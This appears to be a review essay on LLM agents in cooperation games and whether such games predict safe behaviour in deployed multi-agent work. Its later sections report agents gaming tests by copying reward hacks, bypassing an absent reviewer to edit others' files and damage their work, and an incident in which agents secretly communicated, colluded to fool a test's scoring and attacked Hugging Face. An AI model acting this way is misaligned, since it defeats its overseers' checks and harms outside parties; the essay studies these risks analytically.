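Deployed agents will often respond to one another over many steps, which could amplify small differences between prompts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave each player a persona describing its strategic character and wrote the same persona in different formats. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with the "plain" format and 23% with the "descriptive" one.

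When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move, the same change of format shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. The effect was also larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they played copies of themselves, but smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Retaliation could explain the growth, since one early defection can provoke many more. But both copies had the new format, so part of the larger effect may come from changing two players instead of one. For three of the four models, describing the game in terms of morality or risk had less effect than the persona's format. These descriptions made a difference of at most 19 points, again for GPT-5.2.

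Hu, Jiang and colleagues' *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) examined whether cooperation lasts after the conditions that encouraged it are removed. They ran a ten-round public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 3, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups included one or two bots that always gave everything. In some games, players saw what each of the others had given, and in the rest they saw only the average.

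Without bots, contributions typically started at about 55% of a player's wealth and then declined. One bot roughly stopped the decline and two reversed it. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as one bot.

The researchers then had each agent play a single round with nine strangers and no bots. The agent had no record of the earlier game except its own summary of its beliefs. Most agents reverted to self-interest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without internalising a norm of cooperation.

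That is a reason to be cautious about inferring how an agent will behave in one group from its behaviour in another. Describing this as internalising norms adds little, though. Playing a game doesn't change a model's parameters, so only the summary could have carried anything over. The last round also differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

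Hu and colleagues call GPT-4.1 a chameleon. Bots generally lowered what agents gave relative to what they expected from others. But when contributions were public and the group had two bots, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected from others, which the researchers attribute to scrutiny. If they are right, the effect resembles that of scrutiny on people in the dictator game. However, players in the public games also had more information, including that two players gave everything every time, and GPT-4.1 may have been following their example.

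### Unreliable measurement or stable behaviour

If a new persona format can cut a model's cooperation from 98% to 23%, one could conclude that the game measures nothing stable about the model and that a published cooperation rate depends mostly on how the prompt was written.

But this sensitivity may be a stable trait of the model. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on 278 of their scenarios without changing the wording, 92% of the outcomes matched the most common one for that model and scenario, so the models were not choosing at random. Some differences between models also appear in more than one experiment. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, hardly reacted to the community project story, and it hardly reacted to payoffs in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios either. People are sensitive to wording too, as the "Community" and "Wall Street" games showed, and economists treat that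 sensitivity as a finding about people.

When changing an experiment changes its result, the interpretation depends on what the researcher changed. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers first state their claim, then sort the possible changes by whether they are relevant to it. Whether contributions are public is relevant to a claim about cooperation, so a different result shows where the claim holds. If the result depends on the format of a persona, which is irrelevant to that claim, it is a product of how the researchers built the simulation. The order of two equally good options should not matter either, yet success fell by 10.5 points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled it in games where players only had to pick the same option.

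Sensitivity to irrelevant changes in a prompt affects transfer to people and transfer to deployed AI agents differently. People have no persona format, so a model that reacts strongly to one is a poor guide to how they behave. Deployed agents do have prompts, and a developer could make cooperative agents uncooperative just by tidying up a description. For those agents, the sensitivity is a risk worth measuring in its own right.

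Researchers can address sensitivity to wording by running many versions of the prompt and reporting all the results. Horton and his co-authors similarly use simulation to find out whether wording matters. Reporting every version also makes it harder to pick the wording that gave the most striking answer. The spread is more informative than the average, because the average of 98% and 23% is about 61%, which is far from both results.

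Researchers still have to decide which versions to include. A study of agents that share a computing budget would need prompts like the ones those agents receive, probably without a payoff table and with the goal that the agents' owner would set. The goal deserves particular attention because it is one of the main differences between the 2025 experiment and *CoopEval*.

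## Studies of AI agents in more open tasks, and what they mean for AI safety

Even with realistic prompts, a player in the public goods game decides only how many tokens to give. An agent that shares a computing budget with other agents has many more decisions to make, such as whether to run a long or short analysis, ask another agent for help, redo that agent's work or stop early. Its tools also sometimes fail. Nobody tells it the multiplier, so it has to guess how much its work is worth to the group. The budget also belongs to an owner, who gave the agent instructions and may object to how it spends the money.

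AI agents can also affect how the people around them behave. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people who weren't allowed to use AI gave 7.39 of their 20 tokens when others in the group might be using it, compared with 9.53 when nobody was allowed to. The other players were human and made their own decisions, so merely knowing that they might have taken advice from AI cut contributions by about 22%. By contrast, in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people played repeatedly with a bot and responded to how it behaved, not to whether it was labelled human or AI.

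A game that lacks all these features could still predict how agents behave in open tasks if whatever makes a model generous in the game also affects what it does elsewhere. In people, generosity in the game is only weakly linked to behaviour elsewhere.

### Games as predictors of teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is the most direct test of the link in models. The researchers had 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six games in two groups of five. In the public goods game, each player divided 10 tokens between itself, a pot for its own group and a pot for both groups, and the researchers measured how much it gave to its own group.

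The same models then analysed data in teams. Each run used copies of one model in four teams, which prepared a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The agents could run code, read one another's files, send messages and ask another team to redo its work. The teams paid for all of this from a shared budget of $0.50 to $10, and the report stayed unfinished if the money ran out. Across 17,388 runs, GPT-5.4-mini scored the reports for accuracy (whether they contained the correct findings), completeness (whether they had all seven sections) and quality (whether they gave specific numbers, named standard methods, used statistical tests and referred to other teams' work).

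The table shows how many points out of 100 each score rose or fell with an increase of one standard deviation in a game measure.

| What the model did more of in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: gave to its own group's pot | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| Weakest link: chose high effort when everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
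| Collective risk: gave towards a target that all players had to reach together to protect their savings | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Common pool: took from a shared pool whose remainder grew | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| Common pool with punishment: took from the same pool when players could fine each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| O-Ring: took from a shared pool to improve its part of a joint product | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |

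Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well its teams perform. But teams of models that contributed more in the public goods game tended to write less accurate and much less complete reports. A developer using that game to choose a model wouldn't know whether to pick one that contributes more or less.

Each figure compares models with the same scores on the other five games and on several capability tests, so it doesn't show that generous models did worse overall. Such comparisons can also be misleading. The two common pool games involve nearly the same behaviour, but their figures for quality are +65 and −52. Kumar and colleagues attribute the contrast to some models being more sensitive to punishment. A simpler explanation is that models that take a lot in one of these games also take a lot in the other, so the regression can't separate the two games'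 effects and produces large figures that mostly cancel out.

The O-Ring result is the most consistent, since more withdrawal went with lower scores on all three outcomes, but it is hard to interpret. Players pay for what they withdraw, and their withdrawals count as contributions to the joint product. The best outcome requires each player to take about 6 units out of 10, so a player who takes 2 is free riding and one who takes 10 is wasteful. A straight-line relationship misses this difference because it assumes that each extra unit has the same effect. According to the abstract, the better reports came from models that "invest in multiplicative team production", but the negative figures suggest nearly the opposite.

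The researchers controlled for general capability using benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics, along with the model's size and whether it was a reasoning model. They claim only an association, because a more capable model might both play better and write better reports. None of the benchmarks measures skill at using tools or managing a long task, so those skills could still explain part of the result.

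The paper also has only 41 cases to compare, one per model, because a model's game scores are the same in all its runs. Its regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate pieces of evidence and has no term for other differences between models, so its intervals are probably much too narrow.

One part of the experiment avoids these problems because it compares prompts instead of models. Prompting agents to think about what the others know and want moved their play in the games closer to the best outcome for the group. In the data analysis, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by about 2 points and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. So even by Kessler and Vesterlund's undemanding standard, the effect carried over to only one of the three outcomes.

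The workflow is much closer to real work than a game is, but still far from live use. The researchers generated the data themselves and knew the right answers. No customer changed the request halfway through, and no owner looked at the spending. They left out frontier models, partly so that the AI judge would never score its own work. The agents also shared one goal and had no private earnings. They gained nothing by free riding, so an agent that used up the budget was probably inefficient rather than selfish.

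### Agents that don't help when helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated selfishness from other causes of poor cooperation by letting agents help each other at no loss to themselves. They prompted ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. The copies held different pieces of information, and each of their tasks required four pieces. Agents could ask each other for pieces and send them without limit, and the sender kept a copy. Agents that followed the obvious policy of immediately requesting the pieces they needed, sending the pieces others requested and submitting finished tasks would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

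Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for what it needed and submit its tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 26% when a program answered its requests and 86% when it only had to answer them.

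In many of its private notes, o3 treated information as something to trade. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules included no market. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. When they paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent, o3's output nearly tripled.

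The experiment doesn't fully separate capability from cooperation. When o3-mini made its own requests, it answered 95% of the requests it received and reached 50% of the maximum, but it reached only 17% when a program made the requests for it. If withholding were its only problem, automatic requests shouldn't have lowered its performance. Perhaps the number of requests changed how it behaved. The study also covers only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, which is too few to establish whether capability and cooperation are related.

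Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can fail to cooperate without free riding. o3 gained nothing by withholding its information, and badly hurt the group. A low contribution in the public goods game doesn't show whether a model is selfish, has misunderstood the task or is bargaining when there is nothing to bargain over. The remedies also differ, since spelling out the three steps roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, while the bonus helped o3 more.

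### Would more cooperative agents be safer?

Free riding looks like a safety problem because AI agents will share limited resources, such as computing power, energy and access to online services. If each agent takes as much as it can, the resource may fail for everyone, including people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* and *GT-HarmBench* both gave reasons to expect some models to put their own side first.

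In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity supply and were told to keep their own service running. They could store energy, cut their demand, and give to or draw from a shared reserve that refilled itself, but they couldn't communicate. When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet demand, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved it. When demand was 20% above its maximum refill rate, they drained it almost completely in 29 out of 30 runs.

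Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested players would have kept the reserve going if they gave enough weight to the future. By depleting it, the agents harmed themselves as well as one another. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refilled or a failure to coordinate. They tested only one instruction and gave the agents no way to make an agreement, so the result is a warning about one kind of arrangement and may not hold for shared resources in general.

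Models that contribute more may be less likely to wreck shared resources, but cooperation among agents can also harm outsiders. Firms that fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. The standard public goods game can't represent this kind of harm because everyone affected by the pot is also a player.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied harmful help in software projects. Agents had separate tasks and no shared reward. An agent that needed a change to another's file was supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents started making the changes for each other, and such favours occurred in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark. Some tasks contained traps, in which a favour could damage the work of a team that wasn't present. On those tasks, 43.7% of completed favours damaged the absent team's work,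 even though there was always a safe way to make the change.

The researchers built in both the missing reviewer and the traps, so these rates don't measure how often such harm occurs in practice. But they do show that agents will help each other without a reward. An agent that did a favour used only its own permissions and solved a colleague's problem, which most games would count as cooperation. The people harmed had no part in the exchange, and the favour bypassed the person whose job was to protect them.

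*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a large number of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked.

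Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for what they called the "collective". Others shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves, and some made an effort to pass on what they had learned as their runs ended. METR's investigators looked for free riding and noticed none, although they relied heavily on AI to read the records. The group was unusually cooperative by the standards of the public goods game, but its members were cooperating to cheat on a test and attack an outside company.

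The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Agents recruited others that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned a risky experiment because it might have spoiled its own result. In the game's terms, many of these agents were giving away tokens they thought were nearly worthless.

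The incident still shows the risk of using game results to rule out this kind of behaviour. In *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2 almost always defected when the prompt told it to maximise its own points. Later OpenAI models, which had different instructions and could talk to each other, took risks for strangers. The models and conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the game that OpenAI's agents wouldn't act for a group.

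Agents that work together may also spread bad conduct by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments. Agents wrote code for problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

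An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents about the faulty test held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

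Agents may copy a teammate's successful cheat because they infer that the group tolerates cheating, or simply because they learn how to cheat. The effect of the "accepted" label supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that learning the method matters too. The networks all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and when those agents moved on to a second problem, they all followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in any experiment and reported the faulty test instead.

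Conditional cooperation also depends on responding to what others do. An agent that gives when others give would do well in a public goods game with generous partners. If it also cheats when others cheat, the same tendency is dangerous in a team with one bad member. No one has yet tested whether the same models do both.

A high contribution score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe, because it doesn't measure who benefits from the cooperation or whether the agent's owner would approve of it. Players in the game give away their own tokens, while a deployed agent works with a budget that belongs to someone else. An agent that gives half of its computing time to other agents may be helping a project its owner cares about or giving away something its owner needed. An agent that refuses to join in can be the safest member of a group, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Vaid's teams.

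Researchers could add the two missing facts to the game: whether giving harms outsiders, and what the agent's owner wants. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed gains the players a total of 0.6 tokens. If each contribution also took one token from a bystander, the players and bystander together would lose 0.4 tokens, and a considerate player would stop giving. In another version, the owner could tell the agent to save half of its tokens for a later job. A model that gave generously in the ordinary game but held back in these two would be showing some judgement about when to cooperate. A model that gave everything in all three would get the highest contribution score, but it would be the more worrying one because it had harmed the bystander and ignored its owner's instruction.
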